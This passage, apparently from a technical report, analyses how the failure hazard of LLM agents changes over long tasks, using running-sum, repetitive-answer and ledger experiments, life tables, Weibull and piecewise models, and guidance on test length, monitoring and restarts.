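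The way METR measures human time may contribute to this effect. METR (2026) leaves failed human attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It says that treating a failure after several hours as evidence of a longer task would increase the measured lengths. People fail long tasks more often than short ones, so the recorded times are probably too short by a larger factor for long tasks. This would make difficulty for AI seem to grow faster with human time than it does, and raise the estimate of k.

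To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests giving agents progressively longer versions of a task, each beginning with all of the previous version, and running each version many times. The first hour would then be the same work in every version, so researchers could no longer mistake a difference between one-hour and two-hour tasks for a change in the hazard. They could also insert a mistake partway through some runs and measure how much it raises the risk of later failure.

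## Experiments that score every step of a long task

Zhao recommends observing one task at several lengths. A simple way to do this is to have a model repeat one easy operation many times, so that a 100-step task is close to a 50-step task continued for another 50 steps. If researchers also score every step, they can see when the first mistake happened as well as whether the run succeeded.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. The researchers ran the task 100 times on each of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

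All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. That requires an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn, whereas a hazard of 1% would have left 86% of runs without a mistake. The hazard must therefore rise after turn 1. This may be partly because the total starts at zero, so the first turn involves looking up a number but no real addition.

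### First errors and later errors

Sinha and colleagues also report turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. If the total should be 50 but the model has 40, and the next number is 7, an answer of 47 counts as correct. Turn accuracy fell gradually as the conversation went on.

Turn accuracy can fall even when the hazard is constant, because turn accuracy covers all runs, while the hazard covers only runs with no earlier mistake. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 2% of turns until its first one, and on 10% of turns after that. Its hazard stays at 2%, but its turn accuracy falls from 98% toward 90% as more runs contain a mistake.

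| Turn | Runs with no earlier mistake | Hazard of a first error | Error rate across all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 83% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 37% | 2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 14% | 2% | 8.9% |

The overall error rate more than quadruples, although the hazard of a first error never changes.

A high error rate after a first mistake doesn't prove that mistakes cause more mistakes, because some runs may be harder than others throughout. To test whether they do, researchers have to change only the history.

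### Editing the history

Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because each reply was a number, a fully corrected history looked the same as one in which the model had made no mistakes. Correcting the history also avoids the selection effect, because every run reaches turn 100 with no errors in its history, including runs that would normally have failed at turn 10.

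Even with no mistakes in the history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard rose. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the longer context. But the sums also get harder, because the total is typically in the hundreds after 100 turns.

Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so their hazard of a first error stays low. It is harder to tell whether that hazard is constant, because accuracy would still look almost perfect if the hazard rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. The models' accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way.

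Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models could reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Other remedies had drawbacks. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped Gemma 3 12B, but only because the task requires nothing older than the last total. Asking the Gemma models to recheck their totals helped at first, but then made them run out of context sooner. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

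### Whole answers of different lengths

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also used repetitive tasks but scored only whole answers. In one task, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. In another, it adds two long numbers, and in a third, it multiplies Pauli strings, which are strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models had no access to calculators or code. The table shows the length at which each model got half of its answers completely right.

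| Model | Letters to replace (13-letter alphabet) | Digits in each number to add |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |

A constant error rate per step fitted poorly for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short answers, then fell faster than an exponential curve would as answers got longer. Hou and colleagues tried four alternatives, of which a Weibull curve (they call it a stretched exponential) fitted best in 14 cases.

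They don't report the Weibull k, but their other figures allow an estimate. For each curve, they take the gap between the lengths at which accuracy falls to 80% and 20%, and divide it by the length at which accuracy falls to 50%. A constant hazard would give 2.0. Their results range from 0.61 to 1.55, which corresponds to a k between about 3.1 and 1.25. A k in this range means that the hazard rises steadily rather than jumping at a particular length, although they describe the drop in accuracy as a cliff.

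Hou and colleagues suggest that errors spread along the output, but don't settle on a mechanism. Spreading errors can't be the whole explanation, because a completely correct answer contains no error to spread, so the chance of producing such an answer depends only on the hazard of a first error. Self-conditioning could still have played a part, since the models answered ten problems in each reply and a mistake in one could have affected the next.

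They also built a statistical model in which every position in the answer influences every other. It produced a similar drop in accuracy, but only because they assumed these influences stay equally strong as the answer gets longer. When they used the standard assumption from physics, that the influences weaken, the drop disappeared.

Splitting a task into parts tests for constant hazard more directly. If the hazard were constant, a model would be no more likely to succeed by doing two halves separately than by doing the whole task at once. With k = 2, a model that gets the whole task right 50% of the time would get it right 71% of the time by doing each half separately. On the Pauli strings, splitting the problem in two raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro was right half the time from about 80 symbols to 136, and splitting it in three raised it to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less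 on the full task because it often made mistakes when it combined the parts.

This confirms that steps are riskier on average in a long answer than in a short one. Either the later steps are riskier, or a long input makes every step riskier from the beginning. The position of the first wrong letter could show which explanation is right. If only the later steps are riskier, the first 50 letters of a 100-letter answer should contain no more mistakes than a 50-letter answer. Hou and colleagues have published their raw records, so other researchers could check. Results from models that reason before answering would be harder to interpret, because these models may make the mistake while reasoning, where they may work through the letters in a different order.

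### Three hazards in one run

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tests Qwen3-8B on a 400-step ledger task, without letting it reason before each answer. Each message contains a record with a four-character code and two numbers. The model has to number the record, copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it has to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stay in the context, whether right or wrong.

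Serval ran 20 episodes on each of two machines and calculated a separate hazard for each part of the task:

- The record number was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine.
- Copying and adding had a hazard between 0.37% and 0.49% in every part of the run on the first machine. The error rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the rate before it, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 2.3, so the data fit a constant rate but can't exclude a doubling.
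- The hazard of an error about duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it on the first machine. The second machine gave nearly the same result.

The same run therefore had one hazard near zero, one that was roughly constant and one that rose, differences that a single failure rate per step would not show.

The duplicate errors on the first machine show where the rise came from. These counts include repeated errors in the same episode.

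| Error | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed a code from 150 steps earlier | No such cases | 20 of 80 |
| Missed a code from 300 steps earlier | No such cases | 8 of 80 |
| Called a new code a duplicate | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

Codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier didn't become harder to recognise as the task went on. The late errors came from codes that had appeared much earlier and from false alarms, which became more common after the model had seen many codes. The task therefore got harder even though the instructions stayed the same. Serval's design can't separate the effects of the number of codes, the length of the context and the time since the start.

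Serval also checked whether earlier mistakes could explain the rise, by counting only steps with no previous mistake of any kind. The rate of errors about duplicates still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on the first machine, and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the second. This is only weak evidence that the hazard rises even without earlier mistakes, because there were few errors and Serval chose the check after seeing the data.

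In another experiment, Serval added a block of text before every message. When the block was irrelevant prose, the record number went wrong in all 20 episodes on both machines. A list of the codes seen so far had the same effect, although it reduced the errors about duplicates. Neither block had a clear effect on copying or adding.

On the second machine, the hazard for the record number averaged 0.71% per step with the irrelevant prose. At a constant hazard, half of the episodes would have failed by step 98, but the actual median was 114. With the list of codes, the hazard averaged 1.9%, which implies a median of 36, but the actual median was 18. This suggests the risk was higher early on, though 20 episodes are too few to be sure.

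These results also depend on the scoring. Serval's first scoring program gave each line only one label, and a wrong record number took priority over a wrong sum, so the program stopped recording other mistakes once the numbering went wrong. With the list of codes, its estimate of the hazard of copying and adding errors was 0.076%, when the correct figure was 0.52%. Any evaluation that records only one reason for each failure can have the same problem.

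### What recovery changes

Serval edited the history partway through some runs so that the last record number was 10 too high. In all 20 episodes, the model carried on counting from the wrong number. The error rate after the first mistake is therefore 100% by Serval's scoring. It is 0% by the standard that Sinha and colleagues use for turn accuracy, which counts each later line as right because the model correctly adds one.

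When Serval instead stated the correct number before every later message, the model corrected its mistake within two steps in all 20 episodes. Because a model can recover from a mistake like this one, the hazard of a first error doesn't determine whether the task succeeds.

Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong at 2% of steps, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track at 20% of steps. Neither rate changes over time.

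| Length of task | No mistakes at all | On track at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 98% | 98% |
| 10 steps | 82% | 92% |
| 50 steps | 36% | 91% |
| 100 steps | 13% | 91% |

An evaluator who saw only the last column would infer a hazard that starts at 2% and falls almost to zero. Recovery, like differences between tasks, can therefore make success rates level off as tasks get longer. If the model also made an irreversible mistake at 0.5% of steps, the inferred hazard would start at about 2.5% and fall to 0.5%.

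Recovery also makes a late mistake more likely to ruin the result than an early one. In this example, a mistake is no more likely at step 99 of 100 than at step 50, but the model almost always recovers from one at step 50 and has only a 20% chance of recovering from one at step 99.

Sinha and colleagues used a wide range of numbers so that a second mistake would seldom cancel out the first, and they counted a run as successful only if it contained no mistakes. Their task success rates may therefore be too pessimistic for work in which an agent can notice and fix a mistake.

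Recovery may not last, either. Serval repeated the irrelevant prose before every message for 200 steps and gave the model one reminder of the correct number after its first mistake. Of the 15 episodes with a mistake, 5 never recovered, 4 recovered and stayed correct, and 4 recovered for at least five steps and then went wrong again. One more recovered only briefly, and the last had too few steps left to judge.

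A reminder before every message worked much better. The numbering went wrong in none of the 20 episodes, compared with 15 without a reminder and 19 with neutral text of the same length. However, Serval's program had access to the correct number, and an agent doing real work may not.

If an agent can recover from mistakes, tracking only the first one is not enough to predict whether it will succeed. An evaluator also needs to know how often the agent recovers and how soon it makes another mistake.

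### From repeated steps to varied tasks

An agent that fixes a bug has to read code, form a theory, edit files and run tests. Its hazard may rise only because the hardest part comes last, just as the hazard in a conversation could rise because the challenges become more persuasive. But mistakes in real work may be easier to recover from, since the agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, and the running-sum task gives no such feedback.

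Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled self-conditioning. In one example, an agent got stuck in a loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But they judged only failed runs, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it. They did not edit the histories to test whether the first mistake caused the later ones.

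The kind of task matters even among simple ones. In the results from Hou and colleagues, Grok 4 could handle more than twice as many letters as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini could add numbers almost five times as long as Grok could. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested more varied tasks, found that an agent's field of work was the strongest single predictor of how fast its reliability declined with task length. On long tasks, GLM-4.5 Air succeeded 91% of the time in its best field and 50% in its worst.

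One result, that extra context can do harm, does seem to carry over. *Beyond pass@1* gave ten models a way to save notes and see them again on every turn. The notes never improved reliability on long tasks, and they reduced it for some models. This is consistent with Serval's finding that a helpful list can disrupt another part of the task, though the notes also used up some of the agents' limited steps.

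*Staying on Task* (2026) found that failures on long tasks depend on input format and item difficulty as well as context length. It recommends numbering the items, saving the output in sections and splitting the work into smaller units. Hou and colleagues' results support splitting the work, as long as the model can combine the parts reliably.

The three step-by-step studies mostly tested models from 2025, so their error rates are probably out of date. In a more recent test, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), every model still became less accurate at copying as the text got longer. But this doesn't show whether the hazard rises, because a constant risk per character would also make long copies less accurate.

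## Choosing a hazard curve and what the choice changes

The experiments described so far measure time in different units, and some never recorded when a failure happened. The table compares them.

| Evidence | Time scale | Failure times observed? | Pooled hazard | Evidence of change within cases | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshmallow test (Bogdanov and colleagues) | 20 steps | Yes | High at the first step, then low | Weak; two models may have a late rise | Personas and the wording of the first prompt |
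| Challenges to correct answers (Li and colleagues) | 8 turns | Yes, but no published life table | Rises at some point | Fairly strong, because mixing can't cause a rise | Type of challenge |
| METR, success curves | Human time | No | Falls | None, because each task has one length | Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty |
| METR, repeated runs (Zhao) | Human time | No | Same data as above | Suggests a rise for the strongest models | Long tasks may be harder from the start |
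| Running sum (Sinha and colleagues) | Turns | Yes | Rises after turn 1 | Strong for the smaller models | The sums get harder |
| Repetitive answers (Hou and colleagues) | Length of answer | No | Rises | Splitting the task helps | A long input may make every step riskier |
| Ledger (Serval) | 400 steps | Yes | Zero, roughly constant or rising, depending on the component | Weak | Long-distance repeats occur only late |

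The pooled hazard falls in the marshmallow and METR data, which mix very different personas and tasks. It rises in the running-sum and repetitive-answer experiments, where every run does nearly the same work. We would expect this if differences between cases cause much of the fall, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

Among the hazards above zero in the table, only the one for copying and adding in Serval's ledger looks constant, and those data can't rule out that it doubles. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends starting from a hazard that depends on what has already happened, because error rates after an error exceed the baseline in several kinds of task. That is good advice for predicting later errors, but no error precedes the first one, so a constant hazard is still a reasonable null hypothesis for the first error.

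### A procedure

An evaluator with a new dataset can choose a curve in four steps:

1. Make a life table that shows how many cases reached each turn.
2. Fit a constant hazard, at least one monotone curve, and a flexible model with a separate hazard for each turn or block of turns.
3. Compare the models on cases left out of the fitting, and compare predicted with observed failures at each turn.
4. Ask whether a mixture of different cases could produce the shape.

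The life table comes first because, as Serval notes, a constant error rate and a rising one can produce similar survival curves. For the 200 conversations in the section on testing, the constant-hazard model predicts that 57.6% survive past turn 6, and 58% did. But it also predicts 17.6 failures at turn 1, and there were 30.

| Turn | Observed failures | Constant | Weibull, k = 0.74 | Three blocks |
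|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 17.6 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 19 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 19.0 |

The Weibull curve fits turn 1 much better than the constant model does, but fits turn 6 worse. A log-logistic curve has the same problem, with 8.1 failures expected at turn 6. The three-block model (turn 1, turns 2 to 5 and turn 6) matches every turn fairly well, but its blocks come from this same life table, so it needs testing on new conversations.

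For the held-out comparison, the evaluator fits each model to some of the questions and checks how much probability the model assigns to the results on the others. All runs of a question should go in the same set, because otherwise the held-out data will contain near-copies of the data used for fitting. Hou and colleagues compared models on answers of different lengths by leaving out one length at a time.

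The Akaike information criterion (AIC) approximates a held-out test and is quicker to compute. It equals −2 ln L plus 2 for each parameter, and lower is better. For the 200 conversations, it is 571 for the constant model, 569 for the log-logistic, 567 for the Weibull and 559 for six separate hazards. An evaluator who tried only the first three would choose the Weibull and miss the late rise, so a comparison should always include a flexible model.

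Dependence between runs weakens the comparison. Hou and colleagues asked for ten answers in each reply, which made the results vary up to 5.9 times as much as independent answers would. To correct for this, they divided the log-likelihood by that factor before computing the AIC. A factor of 1.8, as in the earlier example of 40 questions run five times each, shrinks the six-hazard model's lead over the Weibull from 8 points to 1.

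Mixing could explain the fall in hazard up to turn 4 but not the rise at turn 6. A user can predict how many conversations will survive from the pooled curve even if the cause is unknown, but a developer who wants to fix the early failures needs to find the cause, which usually requires running the same questions many times.

### Why a k near 1 is not enough

If 40 of the 135 conversations that reached turn 6 had failed there, instead of 19, the hazard would range from 4% at turn 4 to 30% at turn 6. But the best-fitting Weibull k would be almost exactly 1, because the early fall and the late rise would cancel out.

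An estimate of k near 1 can also result from a lack of data. In a six-turn test with ten failures, an estimate of exactly 1 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.7, which includes steeply falling and steeply rising hazards. Even a precise estimate of 1 describes only the pooled hazard, which can stay constant while individual hazards rise.

Serval reports making a related mistake when planning an experiment. The plan counted a remedy as successful if a test for a rising hazard gave a p-value above 0.05. Serval later called this criterion badly designed, because a remedy that reduces errors also leaves fewer errors for detecting a rise.

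Evaluators do better to decide in advance how large a change in the hazard would matter. If a doubling would change a decision, they can call the hazard "constant enough" only when the confidence interval for the change excludes a doubling.

### Which curve to use

A log-logistic curve is a sensible choice when the cases vary a lot in difficulty and the pooled hazard falls steadily, since a mixture of constant hazards can produce exactly that curve. It doesn't suit a test where the risk rises again near the end.

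A piecewise model works well when something changes at a known point, such as when a new kind of challenge begins or a summary replaces the earlier conversation. It is also easy to explain, because each block has its own failure rate. But the hazard jumps at the boundaries between blocks, so the model describes gradual changes in risk only crudely.

When several causes of failure act at the same time, the analyst can add their hazards together. The guide to TemporalHazard writes the cumulative hazard as

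H(t) = μ₁Φ₁(t) + μ₂Φ₂(t) + μ₃Φ₃(t)

where each Φ is the shape of one phase of risk and each μ is its size. The early phase rises quickly and levels off, the constant phase grows in a straight line, and the late phase curves upwards. All three can be present from the start, so the model doesn't need to specify when one phase ends and another begins.

The guide fits this kind of model to 305 patients who had surgery for a heart defect. The early phase adds 0.24 to the cumulative hazard, half of it within two weeks of the operation. The constant phase adds about 0.0005 a month, so it would take about 40 years to add as much. A single Weibull curve has to cover both phases and, according to the guide, fits neither well.

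Each phase needs failures to support it, though. The heart patients showed no late rise in risk during the study, so the guide advises against a third phase. Signs of too many phases include an estimated size close to zero, a very large standard error, and two phases with nearly the same shape. The guide also recommends fixing the shapes at first and estimating only the sizes.

AI evaluators often have an advantage over doctors here, because they can record what went wrong at each step. In the ledger task, Serval could estimate the hazards for copying and for duplicates separately, which is easier than recovering them from a total hazard of about 0.6% early on and 1.5% later.

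### Predicting turns that nobody tested

The 200 conversations stopped at turn 6. How many would have survived past turn 10 depends on what the hazard does next.

| Assumption | Survives past turn 10 |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 8.8% throughout | 40% |
| Weibull curve continues | 46% |
| Log-logistic curve continues | 48% |
| Hazard stays at its turn-6 value of 14.1% | 32% |
| Hazard returns to 5% | 47% |
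| Hazard keeps rising by 7.8 percentage points a turn, as from turn 5 to turn 6 | 11% |

We can't determine from six turns of data which of the last three is right. If the challenge at turn 6 was unusually persuasive, the hazard may return to 5%. If the AI model is becoming easier to persuade, the hazard may stay high or keep rising. The constant-hazard model's 40% falls between these possibilities, but it isn't based on evidence about later turns.

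Even if we knew the hazard stayed at its turn-6 value, the 95% interval for that value would give a survival range of 23% to 39%.

Continuing the 116 surviving conversations for four more turns would be far more informative than fitting another curve. About 63 would survive if the hazard stayed at 14.1%, and about 94 if it returned to 5%.

### When the constant model is good enough

With little data, a model that assumes a constant hazard can predict better than one that lets the hazard vary, even when the true hazard varies. Suppose the hazards in the life table are the true ones, but the evaluator runs only 20 conversations. Estimating a separate hazard for each of the six turns gives a typical error of 6.9 percentage points per turn, because each estimate depends on so few conversations. Using one pooled hazard for every turn gives a typical error of 5.2 points. With 200 conversations,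 the errors are 2.2 points for separate hazards and 4.4 for the pooled hazard, so separate hazards are better. The two models are about equal at 40 conversations.

The constant model can also be adequate for predictions near the middle of the data, since its predicted survival at turns 3 to 6 is never more than about 4 points off. Similarly, Hou and colleagues compared four curves, all more flexible than a constant hazard, and found that their estimates of the length at which accuracy collapses differed by at most 15%. A user who only needs to know roughly where a model fails half the time may not need to choose between those four curves.

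Constant hazards are also useful for rough planning. Sinha and colleagues show that if each step succeeds with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Halving a small hazard therefore doubles the task length a model can complete half the time. With a Weibull curve, halving the hazard multiplies that length by 2^(1/k), which is 3.2 for k = 0.6 and 1.4 for k = 2. The constant model can be a fair guide to the value of a small improvement, but its error grows as k moves away from 1.

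*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the strongest published support for the constant model. Mittal tested nine AI models on four kinds of synthetic task, at lengths of up to 32 steps. Under the AIC, a constant hazard fitted best for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. However, the only alternatives were a straight-line decline and a sudden drop, so the comparison did not test a gently rising hazard.

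Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and took this as evidence of a rising hazard. But those figures seem to include steps after a run's first mistake, so they could fall even if the hazard were constant, as turn accuracy can in the running-sum task.

Even if each system has a constant hazard, that doesn't justify using the same one for all of them. Mittal reports an average success rate of 61% per step, which would give 2% success on eight-step tasks, but projects 42%, probably because the 42% is an average of separate projections for each combination of model and task. This average falls only from 33% at 20 steps to 24% at 100, because the most reliable combinations account for nearly all the remaining successes.

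### How long a test should run

A short test can miss a late rise in hazard. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting each one in turn. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run at 2 and 4 steps and in 87% of runs at 8. Based on that 87%, a constant hazard would predict 76% success at 16 steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. The results suggest only about 15 runs at each length, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

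The obvious remedy is to test at least as many steps as users will need. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that few runs last long enough to provide evidence about late hazards. If 200 conversations have a constant hazard of 8.8% per turn, about 14 will reach turn 30. The standard error of the estimated hazard is then 7.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at turn 1.

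Serval ran into this problem with a four-billion-parameter model. The model's hazard of errors about duplicates seemed to double after step 200, but the later figure came from only 56 steps, so Serval drew no conclusion.

Evaluators can run more conversations, or save the ones that reach a late turn and continue each several times. They can also write an error-free history, as Sinha and colleagues did, so that every run starts at the turn of interest and the sample is large. However, these artificial histories may not resemble the conversations that survive to that turn.

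### When to monitor

The monitor that Li and colleagues built estimates the chance of a failure within the next two turns, given that none has happened yet. In terms of the survival function, that chance is

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t)

In the life table for the 200 conversations, this risk is 21% at the start, 12% after turn 1, 9% after turn 2, 10% after turn 3 and 19% after turn 4. Under the constant model it is always 17%. If a human reviewer checked every conversation whose risk was above 15%, they would check at every point under the constant model, but only at the start and after turn 4 under the life table.

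Turn number alone can't show which conversations need attention, so Li and colleagues added information about the prompts, the question and the model. Their monitor raised an alert in 76% of the conversations that later failed and in 19% of those that didn't. A simpler monitor based only on changes in the prompts did so in 62% and 32%, respectively. The extra information seems to help, but the doubts about how the study scored its survival models may also apply to the monitor.

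### When to restart

If the hazard is constant, restarting a conversation does not change the risk at the next turn. Restarting may lower that risk if the hazard rises over the conversation, or raise it if the hazard falls. In the marshmallow test, for example, a restart would take an agent from an average hazard of 0.68% back to the opening hazard of 6.2%.

The 200 conversations have high risk at both ends, so the best time to restart is in between. If a restart makes the conversation as risky as a new one, two five-turn conversations would both succeed 46% of the time. Ten continuous turns would succeed 32% of the time if the hazard stays at 14.1%, or 47% if it returns to 5%. Restarting after every turn would lower the ten-turn success rate to 20%.

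This calculation depends on why the hazard fell after turn 1. If fragile questions failed early, the questions that survive are robust, and restarting them should be safer than starting new ones. If some runs began with a better first answer, restarting a surviving run would discard that answer.

A restart can also remove information the agent needs. Mittal limited how much of the earlier conversation the models could see but carried forward a record of the current state. The odds of success then fell by 50% each time the task doubled in length, compared with 36% when the models could see all of it. Trimming the context isn't the same as a full restart, but the result suggests that evaluators should test whether a restart lowers the risk before relying on it.

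### Comparing systems whose hazards cross

A final problem is that a single hazard ratio for systems B and C from the first section would depend mainly on the length of the test. B fails mostly at turn 1, while C becomes risky only after turn 4. B's average hazard is 16 times C's over the first four turns and equal to C's over eight. Over sixteen turns, C's average is twice B's if each system's hazard stays at its last value.

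Comparing survival curves avoids this, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as success. If users need all sixteen turns to be correct, B is better because more of its conversations finish without a failure. If every correct turn before the first failure has some value, C is better because it completes an average of 7.8 of the sixteen turns before failing, compared with 6.9 for B.
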